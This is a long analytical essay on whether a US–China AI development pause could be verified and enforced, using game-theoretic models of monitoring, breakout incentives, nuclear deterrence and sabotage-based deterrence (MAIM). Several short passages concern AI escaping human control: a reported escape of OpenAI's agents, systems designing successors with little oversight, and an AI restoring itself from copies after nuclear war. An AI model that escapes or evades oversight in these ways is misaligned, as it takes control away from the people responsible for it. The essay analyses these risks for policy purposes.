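Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would get if both held back.

Let m be the rate at which monitoring would uncover a breakout, in findings per month, and let w be the response window in months. The chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A cheat who is caught in time gets R, because the other country restarts its own programme, and one who isn't gets T. Cheating stops being worthwhile when its average payoff is no higher than C, which works out as

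m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

ξ measures how tempting a breakout is, and here it is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. To deter a breakout with a 12-month window, the detection rate m has to be at least 0.032 per month, so monitoring can take up to 31 months on average to uncover one. Although this average is longer than the window, the chance of uncovering a breakout early is enough to deter it.

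Monitoring also costs something. Let η (eta) be its cost to each country per unit of m, which Gan sets at 27. A country gains C − R = 1.5 from the agreement, so it will not spend more than that on monitoring:

m ≤ (C − R)/η = 1.5/27 = 0.056.

Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. This minimum is the critical window. If a country can respond as soon as it learns of a breakout, the window equals the follower's catch-up time.

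| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Cost, out of a gain of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 |

The time a rival has to respond falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but each country would rather race than pay for them.

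The threat to restart research is much more credible than Plan A's threat to destroy data centres, because a country that discovers a breakout would rather restart its own research (a payoff of 1.0) than wait (0.6). But an agreement that passes both tests can still fail. If each government expects the other to race, both will race to avoid being the only one pausing.

### Why most breakouts would still succeed

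Monitoring at the minimum level makes cheating not worth the risk, even though 68% of attempts would still succeed. A cheat who succeeds gains 0.7, rising from 2.5 to 3.2, while one who is caught loses 1.5, falling to 1.0. Because the loss is about twice the gain, a 32% chance of discovery is enough to cancel the expected gain.

This protects an agreement only against a government that sees the stakes as Gan does and knows the odds, which is not very reassuring for a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe. A government that wants control more, or overestimates its ability to keep the effort secret, might try anyway and would probably get away with it.

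To keep a breakout's chance of success below some limit β, m must be at least ln(1/β)/w. For a limit of 10% and a 12-month window, m must be 0.19, six times the deterrence level and more than three times the most monitoring either country would pay for. Even if both countries spent their entire gain from cooperation on monitoring, a first-day breakout would still succeed about half the time. They could afford the 10% limit only if monitoring cost less than a third as much.

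### What moves the date

Month 18.9 depends on several inputs, and Gan varies them one at a time.

| Change | Last month at which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Responding takes one month | 14.8 |
| Responding takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
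| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

(At month 31.8, the rest of the 36-month pause becomes shorter than the catch-up time, so the leader would restart on schedule before a breakout could succeed.)

Each month of delay in responding shortens the agreement by about four months. The baseline assumes no delay, which is optimistic. A government would need time to check and debate the evidence, then to move customers off its data centres and reassemble teams that had been doing other work. But the government controls much of this delay, and could keep a restart plan ready, as Schelling expected disarmed nuclear states to do.

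Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer. In Gan's simulations, a follower that did as much safety research as the leader would reduce the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. He applies the same reduction to the assumed 10% risk, which becomes 6.8%. Cooperation is then worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, so a breakout is less tempting and both countries are willing to pay more for monitoring. The critical window falls to 5.44 months. This is only a rough estimate of the effect, because it applies a result from one part of the work to an assumption in another.

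A follower with as much compute as the leader relies on its own research rather than diffusion, and that research doesn't slow down as the gap closes. The follower could make up a six-month lag in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two countries would never agree at the baseline monitoring cost. If monitoring cost half as much, they would, but by Gan's formula the agreement would last only about five months.

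China is somewhere between the baseline follower and the leader's equal. IFP, an American think tank, puts about 75% of the world's AI compute in the United States. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or roughly 9% of the world total and about an eighth of the American amount. The baseline follower's own research is equivalent to using 1.7% of the leader's compute. If Chinese researchers used each unit of compute as well as Americans do, an eighth would put China between two of Gan's intermediate cases, in which cooperation ends at month 2.5 and month 8. This comparison is crude because a country's best researchers don't have access to all of its chips. But it suggests that for these two countries the baseline date is more likely to be too late than too early.

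### How far to trust the dates

Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the values of 1 for survival and 4 for control. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's scenario, so they are informed guesses about a situation that has not happened. He says the results depend on these inputs and does not present month 18.9 as a forecast.

Other reasonable inputs give very different dates. When Gan replaces his round numbers with the risks from his simulations, the risk of catastrophe is 2.3% if both countries complete the pause and 80% if they race from the start. A race is then so dangerous at first that a country that caught its rival cheating would keep waiting rather than restart development. The rival can predict this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. After 6.1 months, safety research makes the threat to restart credible, and cooperation works from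 then until month 10.4. In a milder version, where full-speed development carries a 25% risk of catastrophe, the countries gain much less by avoiding a race, so cooperation ends after 0.1 months.

The direction of the effect is much more robust than the dates. If AI takes 36 months instead of 18 to get from automating software engineering to beating the best human experts, the last date moves only from month 18.9 to 19.1. In every comparison Gan makes of more closely matched countries, any window that exists at the start is shorter after two years.

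A follower can overtake a paused leader and still not finish first. In the baseline, suppose the follower cheats on the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months without responding. The follower pulls ahead, but it then has nobody left to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that beats the best human experts, at month 39.6. If only finishing first matters, the follower's breakout achieves nothing. Its shrinking catch-up time is a reason to end the agreement only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it before the leader recovered.

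Gan also assumes that the follower's secret research speeds up as the whole country's compute grows. This is reasonable if the government can fool the inspectors inside its declared data centres. If checks on those sites work, a secret project has only its hidden chips, and inspectors at the chip factories should stop the number of hidden chips from doubling every six months. Solving Gan's equation with no growth in research capacity gives a catch-up time of about 15 months, whether the breakout starts on the first day of a pause or after five years. The catch-up time therefore shrinks only to the extent that a cheating country can use new chips, which makes reliable checks on declared sites more valuable the longer a pause lasts.

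This explains much of the difference from the AI Futures Project's forecast of more than a decade. That forecast is for a cheat that has only hidden chips and must reach a decisive advantage, while Gan's follower has to make up only six months against a leader that is not advancing.

### What monitoring would really cost

On the first day of Gan's baseline, monitoring uses up 57% of what each country gains from avoiding a race. Estimates of what monitoring would actually cost are far lower. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's first verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. Alexander says in *Introducing Plan A* that the technology could be ready in one to two years. Baker calculates that inspecting data centres for large training runs would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. If the expense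 were the only drawback of monitoring, an agreement could probably last much longer than 18.9 months.

Governments may care more about secrecy than about the resources that inspections take. Nuclear negotiators worried about exposing military and commercial secrets, and Baker expects AI negotiators to have the same worry, although he thinks inspection methods that protect secrets could reduce the problem to one that governments have handled before. Gan counts only resources, but he cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness it requires can itself threaten a country's security. A government with this concern might refuse inspections even if they took no resources.

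Some detection rates may also be impossible to achieve at any level of spending. An insider exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme about 17 years after the 1972 convention. That is a rate of 0.005 findings a month, less than a sixth of what the baseline requires on the first day. The comparison is a little unfair, because Western governments had no inspectors in the country. Nobody has tested whether inspectors and chip records could raise the rate sixfold for a hidden AI project.

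### Long pauses and limits on compute

A longer pause is more useful if it holds. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80% in a race to 27% with a 12-month mutual pause, 7% with 24 months and 2.3% with 36. The pauses that would help most are therefore longer than the one his two countries would sustain. (These figures assume that whoever finishes first then makes the rest of the world safe. If the follower's development stays dangerous until it finishes too, a 24-month pause leaves the risk at 79%.)

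Plan A's pause would last five years, from 2035 to 2040. The baseline does not apply to it directly, because the countries in Gan's model pause when AI can automate software engineering, while those in Plan A pause when AI can already outperform the best human experts. The parties would also be much closer to equal after years under a shared ceiling. Between equals, a country that breaks out takes the lead immediately, so cooperation depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. If it must be twelve months of full-speed progress, cooperation lasts until month 12.4, but if six months is enough, the countries never agree.

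Publishing algorithms, as Plan A requires, pushes the parties towards that case. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, whereas halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it only to 13.3. Keeping methods secret therefore delays the follower more than a moderate limit on chips does, and open research removes that delay.

A rising ceiling is easier to defend than a complete pause. Gan shows that a follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the baseline, the leader could keep this pace by using 0.86% of its compute for research, compared with 50% at full speed. But its lead would shrink almost to nothing, leaving hardly any time to respond. If it used 5%, it would always have at least four and a half months. This supports Plan A's approach while its ceiling is rising, but the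 protection would disappear during the five-year pause.

The most direct way to keep the window open is to slow the growth of compute. The figures below come from solving Gan's equations with slower growth and his other baseline values, including a fixed 12 months to catch the leader if it cheats. They assume that the countries plan a long enough pause.

| Compute doubles every | Catch-up time on the first day | Last month at which both countries would cooperate |
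|---|---|---|
| Six months | 12 months | 18.9 |
| One year | 13 months | About 42 |
| Two years | 14 months | About 88 |
| Never | 15 months | No limit |

In the AI Futures Project's figures, compute grows about a hundredfold between 2033 and 2040, or doubles roughly once a year. At that rate, cooperation would end about three and a half years into a five-year pause. For cooperation to last the full five years, the parties would have to keep compute from doubling more than about once every 17 months. This limit is looser than Davidson's ban on new data centres and chip factories, and it would also reduce the danger of a faster race if cooperation collapsed.

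The MIRI draft needs a stricter limit, because Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. Over that time, any steady growth in the compute available to a cheat would eventually leave rivals no time to respond. The draft's restrictions on chip research would slow that growth, and its restrictions on AI research would stop better software from having the same effect. But the draft leaves the chip factories running. If the number of chips kept rising, the cost of monitoring each one would have to keep falling just to hold the total cost steady. In the baseline, it would have to halve in the first two years and fall faster after that. Freezing the number of chips would avoid the need for these reductions.

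## What the first to rearm would gain, and how others would react

Discovering a breakout late does little harm if finishing first brings little advantage. Schelling thought that in a world without nuclear weapons, having the first few would be an enormous advantage, and he based much of his case against abolition on this.

### Schelling's race to rebuild

Nobody has to cheat for the race to begin. A major war breaks out, or looks likely, and every government has to assume that its enemies will start rebuilding nuclear weapons, so it starts too. It might do this in secret, or conspicuously enough for the enemy to notice. One side finishes first, and Schelling saw several things it might then do:

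- bomb the enemy's mobilisation base and demand surrender, while building more weapons to back up the demand
- threaten a nuclear attack unless the enemy stops rebuilding and lets foreign teams search for its scientists, laboratories and hidden material
- kill the enemy's leaders in a nuclear strike and demand that the survivors surrender.

A government could sincerely call any of these self-defence.

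Suppose two countries each need 30 days to build a first weapon, and the second starts only when it notices the first's effort, ten days in. The second country will finish ten days after the first. If the first knows where its rival's bomb plants are, it has those ten days to destroy them without fear of nuclear retaliation. The second country would have been safer starting on suspicion alone, and both countries know that. Schelling wrote that in such a world "the urge to preempt would dominate".

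The example also shows a weakness in deterring rearmament by promising to match it. The promise works only if the plants needed to rearm survive an attack. A government could scatter and hide them, but inspectors have to know where they are, and an attacker may learn what the inspectors know. Schelling raised this problem about proposals to store warheads under inspection, apart from their missiles, and it applies equally to laboratories. He expected intelligence agencies in a disarmed world to treat finding other countries' mobilisation bases as their most important job.

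Ordinary politics could also arouse suspicion. Schelling asked how other countries would respond if a political party, in the United States or elsewhere, campaigned to leave the treaty. A government might start preparing to rearm because an opinion poll in another country showed support for such a party.

As a possible way out, he suggested with little confidence that the parties could agree to rearm together until each had a "minimum deterrent", an arsenal just large enough to make attacking its owner too dangerous. The inspectors who had policed disarmament would check that nobody built more. Governments seem unlikely to reach such an agreement in the first days of a war, but they could draft it years earlier, and the inspectors would already be in place.

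### Replies from abolition's defenders

Bollfrass (2009) defends abolition in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, arguing that Schelling overestimates what a handful of bombs can do, because destroying cities has never won a war. In the American Civil War, the Union burned Atlanta and captured Richmond, but the Confederacy gave up only when its armies were surrounded. Nuclear weapons are not much good at defeating armies, especially in small numbers.

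Like the examples of Suez and Vietnam, this does not address Schelling's main worry, because a few bombs could still destroy a rival's bomb plants if the attacker knew where they were.

Bollfrass is more convincing about enforcement. He expects that states willing to disarm would also set up a stronger enforcement system than the present UN Security Council, with a swift conventional response to any violation. At nuclear zero, a coalition could use conventional weapons to bomb a plant where a state was rebuilding its arsenal, and it would face no nuclear retaliation if it acted before the first warhead was ready.

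He also argues that abolition could happen only after relations between the United States and Russia had greatly improved, so the suspicion that drives Schelling's race would be much weaker. Governments would still have plans to rearm, but they would weigh the consequences before using them. This argument is reasonable for the day a treaty takes effect, but less so for thirty years later, because relations could worsen by then. Bollfrass wrote in 2009, when Washington and Moscow were trying to improve relations. Russia seized Crimea five years later and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022.

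The argument from good relations is even weaker for AI. Both the MIRI draft and Plan A assume that the United States and China could accept restraint while remaining rivals, because their fear of the technology would outweigh their distrust of each other. Any existing suspicion between them would therefore persist under the agreement.

### What a small AI lead is worth

In a disarmed world, a first nuclear bomb would immediately change its owner's position, and everyone knows roughly what the bomb would do. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 to keep Iran from getting even one.

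AI Frontiers argues that AI has so far had no such threshold. American companies have generally led Chinese ones by months, but this lead has not given the United States any obvious power to tell China what to do. Military benefits also take time to arrive. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, cited in an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute, finds that general-purpose technologies such as electricity take years or decades to spread, and that how well a country adopts them often matters more than whether it invented them. An essay in Lawfare argues that a race needs a finish line and competition in AI doesn't have one.

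If all progress were like this, a government that broke an AI agreement would risk a great deal for a slightly better model. But the lack of a threshold makes it harder for other governments to know when to respond. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, weather aircraft with paper filters collected radioactive particles from the explosion. Some senior Americans still refused to believe the Soviets had tested a bomb until they saw more evidence. The Modern War Institute expects no comparable way to detect superintelligence. Governments might argue for months over whether a rival had built it, and the builder might not be sure either.

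### How a small lead could become decisive

The main argument against this reassuring view is that automated research could turn a lead of months into a much larger one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call fully autonomous AI research an "intelligence recursion" and consider it the most plausible route to dominance. They quote Sam Altman of OpenAI imagining AI that does a decade of research in a year, or even a month.

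Suppose, for example, that the leader automates its research three months before the follower does. The table shows the leader's advantage on the day the follower automates its own, measured by how long the same research would take at today's speed.

| Leader's speed after automation | Advantage when the follower automates |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 months of research |
| A decade in a year (10 times) | 30 months |
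| A decade in a month (120 times) | 30 years |

If the follower then speeds up by the same factor, it reaches the leader's old position three months later, so the gap in calendar time has not grown. The leader gains a lasting advantage only if it can use those three months to do something its rival can't reverse.

The leader would probably not have time to deploy new weapons before a follower caught up. Thirty years of military research would produce designs, but the leader would still have to build factories, test the weapons and train soldiers to use them. The American government optimistically estimated that its Golden Dome missile shield would take three years to build. The follower could also steal the leader's models and skip much of the work.

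Software could act faster. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a leader could use its AI to interfere with its rivals' AI programmes. If a cyberattack delayed the follower by three more months, the leader could use that time to prepare the next attack and gradually build up an economic and military advantage. So the dispute depends largely on whether a country could hold its rival back through computer networks alone, before building anything. Nobody has tried this against a rival that has nearly equal AI and would be defending itself.

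The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic reports that its models write most of its code, and the frontier companies believe they may be close to automating research, so the argument is much less speculative than it was a few years ago. But writing code faster is different from doing research ten times as fast. If a rapid acceleration had already begun, the leaders' advantage over other developers should have grown quickly, yet in May the best downloadable models were still only about four months behind the best closed ones. That comparison leaves out whatever companies have not released. It also can't rule out a sudden change later, since progress would look ordinary until a recursion started.

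A government considering a breakout therefore faces a very different gamble from the nuclear one. It would gain little if AI progress stayed gradual, but it might gain more than nuclear weapons could provide if automated research made progress much faster. A leader who sees even a modest chance of the second outcome could find the gamble attractive, and could fear that a rival would too.

### Nuclear weapons that the loser would keep

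At nuclear zero, a country that loses the race to rebuild has nothing to deter the winner with. Under an AI agreement, the loser would still have its nuclear weapons, because neither AI proposal requires anyone to give them up. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025 that this limits how far AI could lead to domination. Economic and conventional military superiority won't be enough to dominate a rival that can still retaliate after being attacked.

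Political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, that nuclear weapons can protect a weak state from a much stronger one. North Korea has less than half as many people as South Korea and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945, a country like that would have needed a powerful ally to be as secure. Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and confrontations between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side may well bid higher if its survival is at stake.

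To escape this, a country with superior AI would have to destroy nearly all its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Fearon doubts that it could do either with confidence. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an attack on submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores, and nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose its plans by flipping coins, which no AI could predict. Even a perfect missile shield would leave other routes open, such as smuggling in a bomb hidden among illegal drugs.

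The LessWrong essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* largely agrees about China but not about other countries. It estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in space to reliably destroy a single North Korean missile as it took off, because most of them would be over the wrong part of the earth at any moment. China has only about 600 warheads, but it could use its own AI to improve its defences and its means of retaliation. Russia has far more warheads but very little frontier AI. The essay argues that Russia's deterrent would mostly give it more time, which a country with no AI of its own could do little with. Smaller nuclear powers would be weaker still.

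The opposing case has become more specific. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, published by AI Frontiers in June 2026, argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth. A country with a lead in AI could then quickly build what it needed for a disarming strike, while its rivals struggled to keep up. This partly answers Fearon's point about factories, since AI would speed up building as well as design. It does less to answer his point about rehearsal, because a leader would still have to risk losing several cities on a plan that nobody had ever tried. The Modern War Institute also notes that the same advances would help countries hide submarines as well as find them.

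On balance, nuclear weapons probably make an AI breakout less rewarding, at least between the United States and China over the next several years. Gan's payoffs show how much difference this could make. He values full strategic control at 4 and assumes that a successful breakout wins all of it, which gives an average payoff of 3.2, compared with 2.5 for cooperating. Suppose instead that the loser's nuclear weapons let it keep a quarter of that control. The payoff from an undetected breakout falls to

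0.8 × (1 + 3) − 0.8 = 2.4,

which is less than cooperation brings. In this case a government has no reason to cheat even if nobody is watching. The numbers are invented, but they show that the temptation can disappear well before the advantage does.

Nuclear weapons reduce the gain from an AI breakout, but they also make it more dangerous to stop one by force. In Bollfrass's disarmed world, a coalition can bomb a secret weapons plant without risking a nuclear war. If a coalition bombs a data centre to enforce an AI agreement, the country it attacks may have hundreds of nuclear warheads.

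### Losing control of one's own system

A rebuilt warhead might explode by accident, but it has no aims of its own. A country that broke the agreement and raced to build superintelligence could end up with a system that nobody controlled, and would then be among the victims. Hendrycks and Khoja think the risk of losing control would be greatest during an intelligence recursion, because AI systems would be designing their successors with very little human oversight.

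Nuclear weapons might not deter such a system. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that an AI could restore itself from copies after a nuclear war, so it might accept losses that no human government would.

The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* describes a game-theoretic paper in which Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman call a race to superintelligence self-defeating. The race makes war and loss of control more likely, which threatens the security each country hoped to gain by winning.

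The risk of catastrophe restrains only governments that believe in it. In Gan's baseline, a lone breakout has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. If leaders thought the chance was 34%, the average payoff from a successful breakout would fall to 0.66 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.5, the same as for cooperating. Leaders who put it at 5% would be more tempted than Gan assumes, however dangerous the project really was. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND argues more generally that leaders' beliefs about advanced AI will affect stability more than the truth will.

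The leaders whose decisions matter have not said what odds they would accept, and events may change their minds. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gave them a real example of lost control, though small compared with what MIRI fears. An optimist could argue that OpenAI stopped its agents and learned from the experience.

Fear of losing control of AI can also make a government more aggressive. If Chinese leaders believed that an American superintelligence would escape, they would have less reason to build their own but more reason to stop the American one. Delaney notes that such an escape would be no better for China than American domination. A promise from Washington to use its AI peacefully would not reassure them, because the people making it might no longer be in charge.

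### Rearming too, sanctions and attack

A government that discovers a breakout can resume its own programme, impose sanctions, sabotage the project or openly attack it.

| Response | To a nuclear breakout at nuclear zero | To an AI breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Rearming too | Restores deterrence if the plants survive | Restarts a race that both sides may lose |
| Sanctions | Little risk, but perhaps slower than the bomb | Little risk, but a project with enough chips can continue |
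| Sabotage | Delays production | Delays training, but copies of the models survive |
| Open attack | No nuclear retaliation before the first warhead | Possible nuclear retaliation from the start |

A government can resume development without anyone else's permission, and it can prepare in advance. But other countries' responses would differ in the two cases because nuclear rearmament has a natural stopping point. Fearon observes that America's thousands of extra warheads don't make it any easier to invade North Korea. Two countries that each rebuilt a few dozen survivable weapons could reasonably stop there, which makes Schelling's agreement on minimum arsenals at least imaginable.

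AI has no equivalent number, since the next model might always matter more than the last. The closest counterpart to Schelling's agreement would be a joint return to development under a ceiling, as in Plan A, but the two governments would have to choose the ceiling themselves and then measure it. The more dangerous they think a race is, the less believable their threats to restart one, as Gan's high-risk case showed.

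Sanctions are the safest response and usually the slowest. They didn't stop North Korea from building its bomb, and Fearon adds that North Korea has not stopped despite overwhelming American power. Cutting off chips would hurt an AI project more directly, but only once the project needed new ones. Sanctions would be most useful against an open, gradual violation, such as repeatedly licensing training runs slightly above the limit.

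Delaney ranks the forceful options from least to most severe: cyberattacks on training runs, covert damage to power lines and cables, assassinations of researchers, missile strikes on data centres, and nuclear attacks, including explosions high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across a continent. He thinks China would be much less likely to use the options near the end of the list.

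### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using this range of attacks as a deterrent. They expect that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence that could dominate it. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's project, so neither could expect to succeed in a bid for dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Unlike Plan A's agreed destruction of compute, MAIM doesn't need the other side's consent.

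Hendrycks and Khoja propose that a government say which kinds of AI development it would consider intolerable, with fully automated AI research as the main example. If a rival goes ahead, the government starts with mild sabotage to show that it is serious, then does more damage if the rival continues. The rival has several chances to stop before anyone fires a missile. Frontier AI is vulnerable to such attacks because it needs enormous data centres that give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and because most companies have poor security.

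MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power retaliates after an attack, but MAIM calls for disrupting an AI project before it succeeds. The deterrent can therefore work even if the victim never learns who sabotaged its project. MAIM does not require a treaty, but Hendrycks and Khoja think it could lead to one and then help enforce it, since wary rivals would not accept a halt without a way to detect and stop violations.

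MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) agrees that states would not ignore a rival's superintelligence but doubts that the threats would deter the rival from building it. Its main objection is that AI research becomes automated gradually, so a rival could advance in steps that each seem too small to justify an attack. By the time thousands of AI systems were openly designing their successors, it might be too late. Even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign spy would know less.

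Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, and that deterrence often works without a precise line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. This example shows that a vague threat can prevent an extreme act, but it is imperfect because a blackout is obvious and automated research isn't. An agreement would help because a threat could then refer to something that inspectors can recognise. Under the MIRI draft, for example, one large unapproved training run is a breach, whatever the model can do. *Refining MAIM* itself recommends earlier thresholds of this kind, based on chip production or the concentration of chips in data centres.

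Hidden progress is a harder problem. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. But MIRI notes that a government can credibly threaten to punish violations only if it can detect them, and it needs inspections to do that. A treaty with inspectors already in place would solve this problem for declared sites, but not for secret projects, because governments can't sabotage a data centre they haven't found.

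Even if a government found the project, sabotage might only slow it down. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected about 11% of those it could have reached. Developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier saved version. In the war games described in the MIRI essay, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but its author had never seen this stop development. War games are weak evidence, as the essay says, but the problem is real. If damaging the project is not enough, the government has to threaten other things its rival values, which makes a wider war more likely.

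Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, add that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat of sabotage or is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to keep it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would still slow the project and force its owners to spend heavily on protection. That would help, but it falls short of deterrence. The threat deters better under an agreement, because a state that complies keeps its permitted AI and could lose that too if it cheats.

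Delaney puts the chance that MAIM would delay American AI by at least six months without any treaty at about 25%. This is the product of three estimates: a 70% chance that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China then carries out enough sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States then backs down. These are one researcher's judgements about an open race, but the last estimate suggests a danger for any agreement too, since the sabotaged country might retaliate instead of backing down. Mueller expects that some attacks would be too small to bring a nuclear response, but that nobody could say in advance where the limit was.

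Some ways of making sabotage safer would create other dangers. Delaney suggests that governments that favour MAIM should build data centres far from cities, so that attacks kill fewer people. Delaney also suggests that they avoid the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what they are doing and don't have to use missiles. But weaker cybersecurity would help spies and criminals copy the model weights, and no government could get the copies back.

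Others at RAND would rather reduce what a country could gain by moving first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making America's AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing to counter new weapons that a rival's AI might produce. If a country could withstand a rival's breakthrough, its leaders would feel less pressure to strike before it happened. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as an example of a state that started a disastrous war because its leaders thought waiting would be worse.

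Under an agreement enforced by threats, a country that strengthens its data centres against attack has less to fear from a rival, but is also harder to stop if it decides to break out of the agreement.
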